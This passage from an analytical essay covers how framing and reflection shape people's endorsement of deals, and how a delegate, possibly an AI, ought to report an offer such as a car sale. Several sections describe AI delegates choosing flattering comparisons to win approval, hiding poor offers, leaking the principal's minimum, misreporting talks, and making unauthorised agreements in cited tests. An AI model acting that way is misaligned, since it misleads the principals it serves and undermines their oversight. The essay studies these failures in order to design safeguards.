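The last row of the table bears directly on reference points. In one frame, students chose what to do at 50 without having faced the first choice. In the other, they planned everything from 35, so those who took the risk had turned down a certain $100,000 to get there. The options at 50 were identical, but students who treated the two situations differently mostly continued to do so. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the sum a person gave up may act as a reference point that some people stand by on reflection. Their evidence is incomplete, because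 the simple model they tried predicts that giving up a sure sum makes people bolder, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. If the suggestion is right, an owner who turned down $9,400 for her car last week might judge $9,000 differently from an owner who never had that offer, even after reflection.

On average, the students revised towards the riskier plan. Using a statistical model, the researchers attributed this to fewer errors, with no change in the students' average attitude to risk. They had also expected students to move towards the answers they gave in the simpler frames, but found no sign of this. None of the seven frames predicted the students' final answers. A delegate therefore can't use the principal's answer to the plainest description of a deal as a substitute for the principal's reflection.

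### How people explain their conflicts

Most of the returning students also gave a reason each time they changed an answer or refused to. Combining these reasons with the shares of conflicts they removed (46%) and kept (54%) gives an estimate of what happens to 100 conflicts. The estimate is rough, partly because a programming error left out the reasons for one type of revision.

| What the student did | Reason | Conflicts out of 100 |
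|---|---|---|
| Changed an answer | Made a mistake the first time | 21 |
| Changed an answer | Answering the questions changed what they wanted | 18 |
| Changed an answer | Options equally good, unsure, or another reason | 7 |
| Kept both answers | The situations are different enough | 31 |
| Kept both answers | Options equally good | 13 |
| Kept both answers | Unsure, confused, or another reason | 10 |

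Only about a fifth of the conflicts ended with a student admitting a mistake, and more ended with a student defending both answers. The 18 in the second row are the hardest to interpret. Benjamin and colleagues count them as support for consistency because they think reflection helped the students understand their preferences better. But a student who says that the questions changed what she wanted may be describing a new preference, which would fit Slovic's view that people construct preferences as they answer. A car owner who settles on $9,000 in this way has reached a verdict that she didn't hold before the delegate asked.

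### Rules that people endorse and then break

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, choose among lotteries for real money. Before seeing any lotteries, participants considered six rules, one of which said that a person who prefers A to B and B to C should choose A over C. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and about 85% let the rule choose. As a control, the economists also offered the opposite of each rule, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, and only 11% accepted those.

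Participants then chose among lotteries that the economists had picked because they often lead people to break the rules. People who had endorsed a rule were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had not endorsed it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, each participant saw every case where their choices broke a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing. The table also includes a shorter online experiment with 500 people on a single rule, independence. Under this rule, someone who prefers one lottery to another should keep that preference when the same third lottery is mixed into both. Savage used closely related reasoning when he ignored tickets 12 to 100.

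| Clash with | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the clash | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six rules, laboratory | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Opposites of the six rules, laboratory | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |
| Independence, laboratory | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

In the laboratory, people mostly sided with the rule when their choices broke a sensible one, but stood by their choices when the rule was silly. Online, however, people were as willing to change their choices to fit the opposite of independence as to fit independence itself. Many who accepted the opposite rule had probably misunderstood it, since people who did badly on the comprehension questions were more likely to choose it. Even so, participants who revise their choices may just be going along with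 a rule they have already accepted.

Fatigue may explain why people left some of the clashes in place. In a version of the experiment where choosing without the rule cost $1, people left 33% of clashes in place at their first chance to revise and 65% at their last. A principal who gets a long list of comparisons might also stop trying to reconcile them.

If people revise mainly to fix mistakes, more reflective people should be better at correcting themselves. The online participants took a test of ten puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Among those with below-average scores, 36% changed their choices to fit independence and 17% dropped the rule. Those with above-average scores were less likely to change their choices (27%) and more likely to drop the rule (30%). Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that these are only correlations. People who found the lotteries hard may instead have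 welcomed a rule that decided for them.

### Arguments that work in both directions

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published a less encouraging test in 1974. They gave 29 people a version of Allais's puzzle with imaginary money. People who had broken Savage's principle then read the case for it, people who had followed it read Allais's case for breaking it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. In another of their experiments, people read arguments on both sides before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, although most followed the principle in the Allais problem.

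The choices of 29 people between imaginary sums are weak evidence. Experimenters later repeated the test for real money with 147 people recruited at the University of Osnabrück. At first 87 followed the principle and 60 broke it. After reading the arguments, 65 people switched sides, but the totals barely changed because they switched in both directions. 32 people who had broken the principle now followed it, and 33 who had followed it now broke it, which left 86 following it and 61 breaking it.

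Everybody in that experiment read an argument, so some of the 65 might have changed sides simply because they were asked twice. The arguments did have some effect, because afterwards the people who broke the principle mostly did so in the way Allais had defended, which was not true before. A delegate who leads the principal's reflection can choose which argument the principal hears. "Your target was only a hope" might persuade the car owner to accept $9,000, and "you set that target for a reason" might persuade another owner to refuse it.

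These results conflict less with Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory findings than they appear to from the headline figures. On independence, the rule closest to Savage's principle, participants changed their choice in about a third of their clashes and left almost half as they were. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that only a handful of experiments have tried to separate mistakes from intended choices, so researchers have little to compare.

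### Correction, tidiness or a hint?

Someone who changes an answer may have noticed a mistake. She may also want her answers to match without caring much which one she changes, or she may have guessed what the experimenter hopes to see.

The contrast between 46.0% and 1.9% in the retirement study rules out the possibility that students changed answers just for the sake of changing, but the study's design may have hinted that their answers should match. The screens for conflicting pairs told students that they had chosen one way, "but in another question" the other way, while the screens for matching pairs had no such wording. The options also carried the same letters across frames, which may have suggested that students should pick the same letter twice. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge both problems. Almost no students said that they had revised to please the experimenters, though few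 people would admit to that.

The opposite rules give a rough idea of how much a hint can change people's choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory participants who had accepted both a rule and its opposite changed their lottery choices in 40% of clashes with the sensible rule and 19% of clashes with its opposite. If the 19% reflects compliance or confusion, a little under half of the 40% might too. By the same reasoning, compliance or confusion might explain all of the changes that online participants made in clashes with the sensible rule.

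If students uncover a real preference when they revise, rather than just making their answers match, they should uncover the same one a few weeks later. Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's answers to the same question across two sessions. The answers agreed 68.1% of the time before reconsideration and 72.2% after it, compared with 49.2% for random choice. Most students faced different sums of money in the second session, which is a good reason to answer differently. Among those who faced the same sums, agreement rose from 72.5% to 77.7%.

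That rise is evidence of some real correction, but it is small. Students' disagreement with their own earlier answers fell by about a fifth, from 27.5% to 22.3%, while conflicts between frames within each session fell by about half. If students had been correcting random errors in a fixed preference, the two should have fallen by similar proportions. Much of the revision therefore probably made the day's answers match each other without bringing them much closer to what students would say the next month. Some students' tastes may also have changed in between, and the comparison with equal sums covers only a minority of students.

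Some conflicts do end in correction. Students had fewer conflicts at the start of the second session than at the start of the first, even when the sums were new and they could not have been repeating remembered answers. Probably between a fifth and two fifths of conflicts end in correction, depending on how one counts the students who said that the questions had changed what they wanted.

### When two verdicts remain

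The car owner may see her minimum and her target side by side and still accept $9,000 under one description and refuse it under the other. How the delegate should interpret this depends on her reason. If she says that the situations differ, as the students did in most of the conflicts they kept, she may see two deals where the delegate sees one, as she might if the car had been her father's. In that case, both verdicts are her considered judgments, and the delegate has to find out which deal she thinks the buyer is offering.

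If she says the money and the car are about equally good, she endorses either outcome, and the delegate does her little harm whether or not the car sells. But if she doesn't know which she prefers, she has not endorsed either yet. Her last answer has no more authority than the one before it, so a delegate who stops asking as soon as she says yes has chosen her verdict for her.

Endorsement can therefore work as a standard for some offers and not for others. Before reflection, the owner's limit was $8,000 with her minimum in mind and $9,200 with her target in mind. If reflection moves the two limits to $8,600 and $9,000, she endorses any offer of $9,000 or more and rejects any offer below $8,600, and the range in which her answer depends on the frame shrinks from $1,200 to $400. An offer of $8,800 is still in that range. If she freely approved it, the delegate would have permission to sell,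 but her approval would be poor evidence that the delegate had got her a good deal.

Some of the conflicts the students had resolved came back within weeks, so an owner who settles on one answer on the day of the sale may again give different answers in different frames a month later. That doesn't invalidate her approval, since she had to decide that day. But anyone who judges delegates by whether their principals endorse the deals could get different scores depending on when they ask.

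## How should a delegate report a deal, and how can frame dependence be tested?

The car owner judges an offer from a description, so she and her delegate need a rule for describing offers. Suppose the buyer has offered $9,000 and the delegate must ask for her decision. The four rules below differ in who picks the comparison figures and when. The case for each rule is inferred from experiments that used one or two comparisons and did not test whole reports against one another.

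### Four reports on one offer

The simplest rule is to report the terms and nothing else.

> The buyer offers $9,000 for the car as it stands, with no warranty. He will pay by bank transfer on Friday and collect the car that day. The offer is open until Thursday evening. Do you accept?

The delegate can't make the price look better here by choosing a favorable figure to compare it with. But the owner will still compare $9,000 with whatever number she already has in mind, and the delegate may have lowered that number by conditioning her, as some estate agents do. The rule also lets the delegate leave out facts she needs. She would not learn from this message that similar cars sell for $9,400, or that a second buyer has asked to see the car.

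Under another rule, the delegate adds one comparison of its own choosing.

> The buyer offers $9,000, which is $1,000 more than your minimum. He will pay by bank transfer on Friday. Do you accept?

This rule prevents only false comparisons, and only if somebody checks them. It lets a good delegate, which knows more than the owner, pick the figure that matters most, such as a rival offer of $9,200. But the owner can't tell a good delegate from one that always picks the figure clients like to hear. Banning comparisons with numbers she supplied would help, since the delegate would have to tell her something new. The delegate could still choose between the market price and the buyer's first offer of $7,500.

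The owner can also fix the comparison herself before the talks begin.

> The buyer offers $9,000, with payment by bank transfer on Friday. You asked me to compare offers with this month's sales of the same model. There were nine, and they averaged $9,400, so this offer is $400 lower. Do you accept?

The delegate can no longer choose a figure after seeing the price, but the instruction has to be precise. Suppose the nine cars sold for $8,600 to $10,200, in steps of $200. If the owner had asked only for "similar cars", the delegate could have left out the four most expensive ones because they had lower mileage. The other five averaged $9,000, so the offer would have matched the market exactly.

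The delegate can still influence the owner while she is choosing, especially if she asks it which comparison to use. Her figures can also go out of date. In some of Liu's tests, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that delegates reached after the change met the old limit but not the new one. A delegate that bargains with an old figure may well compare the deal with that figure in its report too.

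Finally, the delegate can give a full set of comparisons in a fixed order and name the source of each. The owner would see this table after the terms.

| Comparison | Figure | The $9,000 offer is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other offers open today | none | | message log, attached |
| Advertising again | $8,770 on average | $230 higher | delegate's estimate: 40% chance of $9,400, otherwise $8,600, less $150 in costs |
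| This month's sales of the same model | $9,400 on average | $400 lower | nine sales, attached |
| Your minimum | $8,000 | $1,000 higher | your instructions |
| Your target | $10,000 | $1,000 lower | your instructions |
| Buyer's first offer | $7,500 | $1,500 higher | message log, attached |

The delegate can't leave out an unfavorable row of the table or move a favorable one to the top. It can still skew its estimate, since a high enough chance of $9,400 would make refusing look right. One sale can't show whether a 40% estimate was honest, but a firm that handles hundreds of sales can check whether about 40% of the cars given that estimate later sold for the higher price. A delegate could also undermine the table's neutrality with a cheerful covering note, so the rule has to apply to the whole message.

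For a car or a house, the full set seems the best of these rules, provided the owner can remove rows in advance. She might not want a reminder of her target, and if her disappointment counts as part of her welfare, sparing her is a benefit. Someone whose delegate makes dozens of small purchases a week will not read a table for each one, so a comparison she fixes in advance suits her better.

### Can a list protect anyone?

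People may ignore a list, and a long one may tire them, as the lottery task apparently tired Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants. The bar magazine Washington Lawyer (2020) advises lawyers that clients are more likely to consider advice seriously if reports are concise and light on jargon. Six rows is probably near the limit for most readers, which is a reason to put the owner's real alternatives first. Even a careful reader may be swayed, since a single question swayed Schaerer and colleagues' sellers, who knew both of their figures.

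The order of the rows is a frame, because an owner who reads about her alternatives first may judge the deal differently from one who reads about her target first. Fixing the order stops the delegate from choosing an order to suit the price it got, though it does not remove the order's influence. A firm can also measure that influence by reversing the rows for a random half of its clients.

No report is neutral, since even leaving out every comparison affects the principal's verdict. A format therefore can't be justified on the ground that it shows the deal as it really is. But a reporting rule can still require the delegate to use the same format it would have used if the price had been $500 higher or lower. Under such a rule, a delegate that gets $9,400 and one that gets $9,000 report their results against the same figures, so the worse result can't be judged better because of a more favorable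 comparison.

### When should an adviser try to change the client's mind?

Lawyers have long faced a version of this problem, because a client may refuse a settlement that looks good to the lawyer. In their 1997 article, Guthrie and Korobkin distinguish clients who disagree because of a cognitive error from those who have different preferences and goals. They conclude that lawyers make dispute resolution more efficient only when the client is making an error.

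In *The Lawyer's Role in Client Counseling*, Mojašević (2015) advises that a lawyer who recognises an error should help the client see it and its consequences, but should leave the decision alone if the lawyer finds a difference in preferences. Mojašević contrasts this with a model of complete client autonomy, in which the lawyer explains the alternatives but gives no advice even when asked, and with a paternalistic model, in which the lawyer overrides the client.

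Reference points are hard to classify as errors or preferences. Mojašević's example of a preference that the lawyer should respect is a client who wants a trial because the award could restore the position she was in before the harm. She is comparing the offer with what she lost, and the same comparison produced a framing effect in Korobkin and Guthrie's earlier experiment. Her refusal could therefore be an error or a preference, and the lawyer has to ask for the reason. A client may need $30,000 for a hospital bill, or she may have forgotten to deduct her legal fees, a mistake the lawyer can point out without guessing at her real wishes.

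Mojašević also justifies steering clients away from trial on the grounds that trials are expensive for society, but a delegate who acts on that reason is no longer serving only the client.

Advisers have their own frames too. Guthrie and Korobkin's data suggested that lawyers judge settlements more coolly than other people, but Wistrich and Rachlinski (2013), in *How Lawyers' Intuitions Prolong Litigation*, count the framing effect among the illusions that lead lawyers to settle too late. According to the magazine Canadian Lawyer, they found that lawyers were more reluctant to recommend the same offer after more time and money had gone into the case, and that experience made little or no difference. A delegate who has haggled over a car for three weeks may likewise urge the owner to hold out. The owner is better protected if she reads the comparisons before the advice, and if the delegate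 gives the reason for that advice.

### The duty to inform

American law already requires human delegates to report more than a deal's terms. The best-known statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which courts often follow although it isn't legislation. DeMott explains in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law* that an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal the facts it knows that are material to its duties. The law generally treats the principal as knowing such facts even if the agent never reports them, so she can be harmed by what the agent withholds.

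The duty covers facts about the agent's own conduct. In one case DeMott describes, the chief executive of Yahoo withheld information from the board about changes to a senior colleague's pay package, and the court held that she may have breached her duty. By the same reasoning, a delegate that accidentally revealed the car owner's $8,000 minimum ought to tell her. That fact would change how she sees a price of $8,000 more than any comparison in the table would.

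DeMott gives two limits. The agent need not pass on facts if doing so would violate a superior duty to someone else, and the principal can say that she doesn't want a particular type of information. Under the second limit, the owner may lawfully have her target, or even the market price, left out of the reports she receives.

A report that gives only the terms would often fall short of this duty, because a rival offer is plainly material and the price of similar cars usually is. According to the California Department of Real Estate, estate agents there must fully disclose all material facts and also "explain" and "counsel" about them.

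The duty applies less clearly to a flattering comparison with the owner's own minimum, which neither adds a fact nor hides one. A delegate that picks the comparison just to win approval arguably breaches its general duty to act loyally for the owner's benefit, but the owner would struggle to prove why it chose that figure. The Restatement's strictest disclosure rule applies when an agent needs consent to something otherwise disloyal, such as selling the car to the agent's own business. The agent must then disclose every material fact that it knows or should know "would reasonably affect the principal's judgment". The word "reasonably" matters because a reminder of the owner's minimum may well affect her judgement without giving her a reason to change it.

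Enforcement is weak even for human agents. *Settlement Malpractice* argues that established legal principles shield lawyers from almost all accountability for how they negotiate. The legal position of AI delegates is even less certain. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement's comment that a computer program can't be an agent "at present" and is merely an instrument of the person using it. Legal scholars disagree about whether that should change. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) draws on the same body of law, and its list of an agent's duties includes passing on information gained during the relationship. Until courts decide, a car owner who uses an AI delegate may have a claim against the company that provides it, but she can't assume that the company owes her the same duties as a human agent.

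### What price-claim law would and would not reach

Shops, unlike delegates, face detailed rules about comparing a price with an earlier one. In the European Union, Article 6a of the Price Indication Directive (98/6/EC) requires a trader who announces a price cut to state the earlier price. With some exceptions, this must be the lowest price the trader charged in at least the 30 days before the cut.

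Suppose a shop sells a coffee machine for €80 for a week, raises the price to €110, and two weeks later offers it for €88 as "20% off". The reduction from €110 is real, but the shop can't announce it because the lowest price in the last 30 days was €80. In September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled on leaflets from the supermarket chain Aldi Süd that advertised a percentage cut from the most recent price and printed the 30-day low separately. The court held that a trader must calculate the percentage itself from the 30-day low.

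The US Federal Trade Commission's Guides Against Deceptive Pricing (16 CFR Part 233) let advertisers choose the comparison but require the figure to be genuine. A former price should be one at which the seller openly offered the product, in good faith, for a reasonably substantial time. The guides give a deceptive example in which a retailer who usually sells a pen for $7.50 asks $10 for a few days, expecting almost no sales, and then advertises it as "Were $10, Now Only $7.50". The guides are not binding law, so the Commission has to act against offenders under its general power over deceptive practices.

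The European rule resembles the report in which the owner fixes the comparison in advance, except that the legislator fixes it. The American guides resemble the report in which the delegate picks one true comparison.

Neither the directive nor the guides would normally apply to a delegate's report to its own principal. The directive governs prices that traders set for consumers, and the guides govern advertising. The car owner's delegate isn't selling her anything at $9,000 or announcing a price cut. Her minimum can't be a fictitious former price either, because she chose it. A rule requiring truthful reports would stop the delegate from inventing a market price of $8,500, but it would allow all four truthful comparisons.

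General consumer law goes further. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive can treat a presentation as misleading even if every fact in it is correct, and a company that provides AI delegates to consumers is a trader. A claim such as "we saved you $2,000", measured from an opening price that nobody pays, might fall under the directive. A court would probably be more reluctant to condemn a true reminder of the owner's limit. The most useful part of the European rule to borrow is its method of choosing the comparison before anyone knows which figure will make the price look best.

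### Measuring frame dependence

A firm that sells cars for its clients could test how much its reports influence them by randomly assigning each client one of two reports that differ only in the comparison. For example, one could compare the sale price with the client's minimum and the other with her target. Software should write both from one template so that length and tone don't differ. The comparisons should give clients no new information, which rules out including the market price in only one report.

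The number of clients depends on the size of the effect the firm wants to detect. Suppose approval is 65% under one report and 75% under the other. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.65 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 326 people

A slightly more cautious formula gives 329, so the firm should plan for about 330 clients per group. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% would take about 1,250 per group. For a gap as large as the one between 78% and 52% in the earlier example, 52 clients per group would be enough.

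After recording the first answer, the firm shows each client the other report and asks again. Another group should see the same report twice, because some people change their answers when asked again. With 330 people, the firm can measure a reversal rate of 12% to within about 3.5 percentage points. The second answers also show whether any clients approve only under the harsher report. The calculation of the share of consistent principals has to assume that none do.

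The approval rates could then move in several ways.

| What clients do | Minimum first, then target | Target first, then minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the latest report | 75%, then 65% | 65%, then 75% |
| Keep their first answer | 75%, then 75% | 65%, then 65% |
| Settle on one verdict | 75%, then 70% | 65%, then 70% |

The pattern in the last row looks like reflection, but both groups would also end at 70% if half of the clients whom the frame sways happened to follow the latest report and the other half kept their first answer. Showing everyone their original report again would distinguish the two explanations. The rates will stay at 70% if clients have settled on an answer through reflection, but will return to 75% and 65% if half of the swayed clients follow the latest report.

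Testers can measure the effect in money by adding groups that judge different amounts. If 75% of clients approve $9,000 when the report mentions their minimum, and 75% approve $9,400 when it mentions their target, then the deal must be $400 higher to get the same approval rate with the target.

The participants should be people, since the language models that Takenami and colleagues tested hardly lowered their ratings when the price got worse. The participants should also have something at stake. A firm with real clients can run the test on real offers, as long as the first answer isn't binding and every client sees both comparisons before committing. Otherwise some clients would sell their cars only because of the comparison they were randomly assigned.

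### What a developer could do with the result

A company that builds AI delegates could run the test on several formats and adopt the one where approval depends least on the comparison. It could also have software, rather than the model, word the report. Liu tested two safeguards on one model. Adding a checklist of legal duties to the instructions made no significant difference to how often the delegate represented its principal faithfully. Code that blocked unauthorised binding steps removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it did not control what the delegate disclosed in its messages. If the same pattern holds for reports, software that fills in a fixed table from the negotiation record should work better than an instruction to report fairly.

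The same format matters for training. In the example above, the $9,000 and $9,400 offers both get 75% approval, so a developer who trains on approval has no reason to prefer the delegate that brings in $400 more. Showing raters both prices in one table should restore the difference.

The results could also help a developer with worse intentions, because they show which comparison wins the most approval. A company would therefore be wise to commit to a format before running the test, or to let an outside auditor see the results.

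Even in a well-chosen format, approval remains a poor measure of faithfulness because clients can approve only what they see. A delegate that relays ten offers, nine of them poor, may have an approval rate of 10%, while one that hides the nine poor offers may have a rate of 100%. Clients may also approve a price because they don't know that the delegate revealed their minimum to the buyer or misreported the talks.

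A profit doesn't show that the delegate did its duty either. Of the agreements in Liu's tests that broke at least one duty, 29% still gave the principal more than her limit. To judge a delegate, a tester needs to compare its claims with the message log and its price with what the buyer would have paid. In a simulation, the tester sets the buyer's limit, so the second comparison can be exact. A $9,000 sale is a good result if the buyer would have stopped at $9,100 and a bad one if the buyer would have paid $10,500, but the owner would see the same report in both cases.
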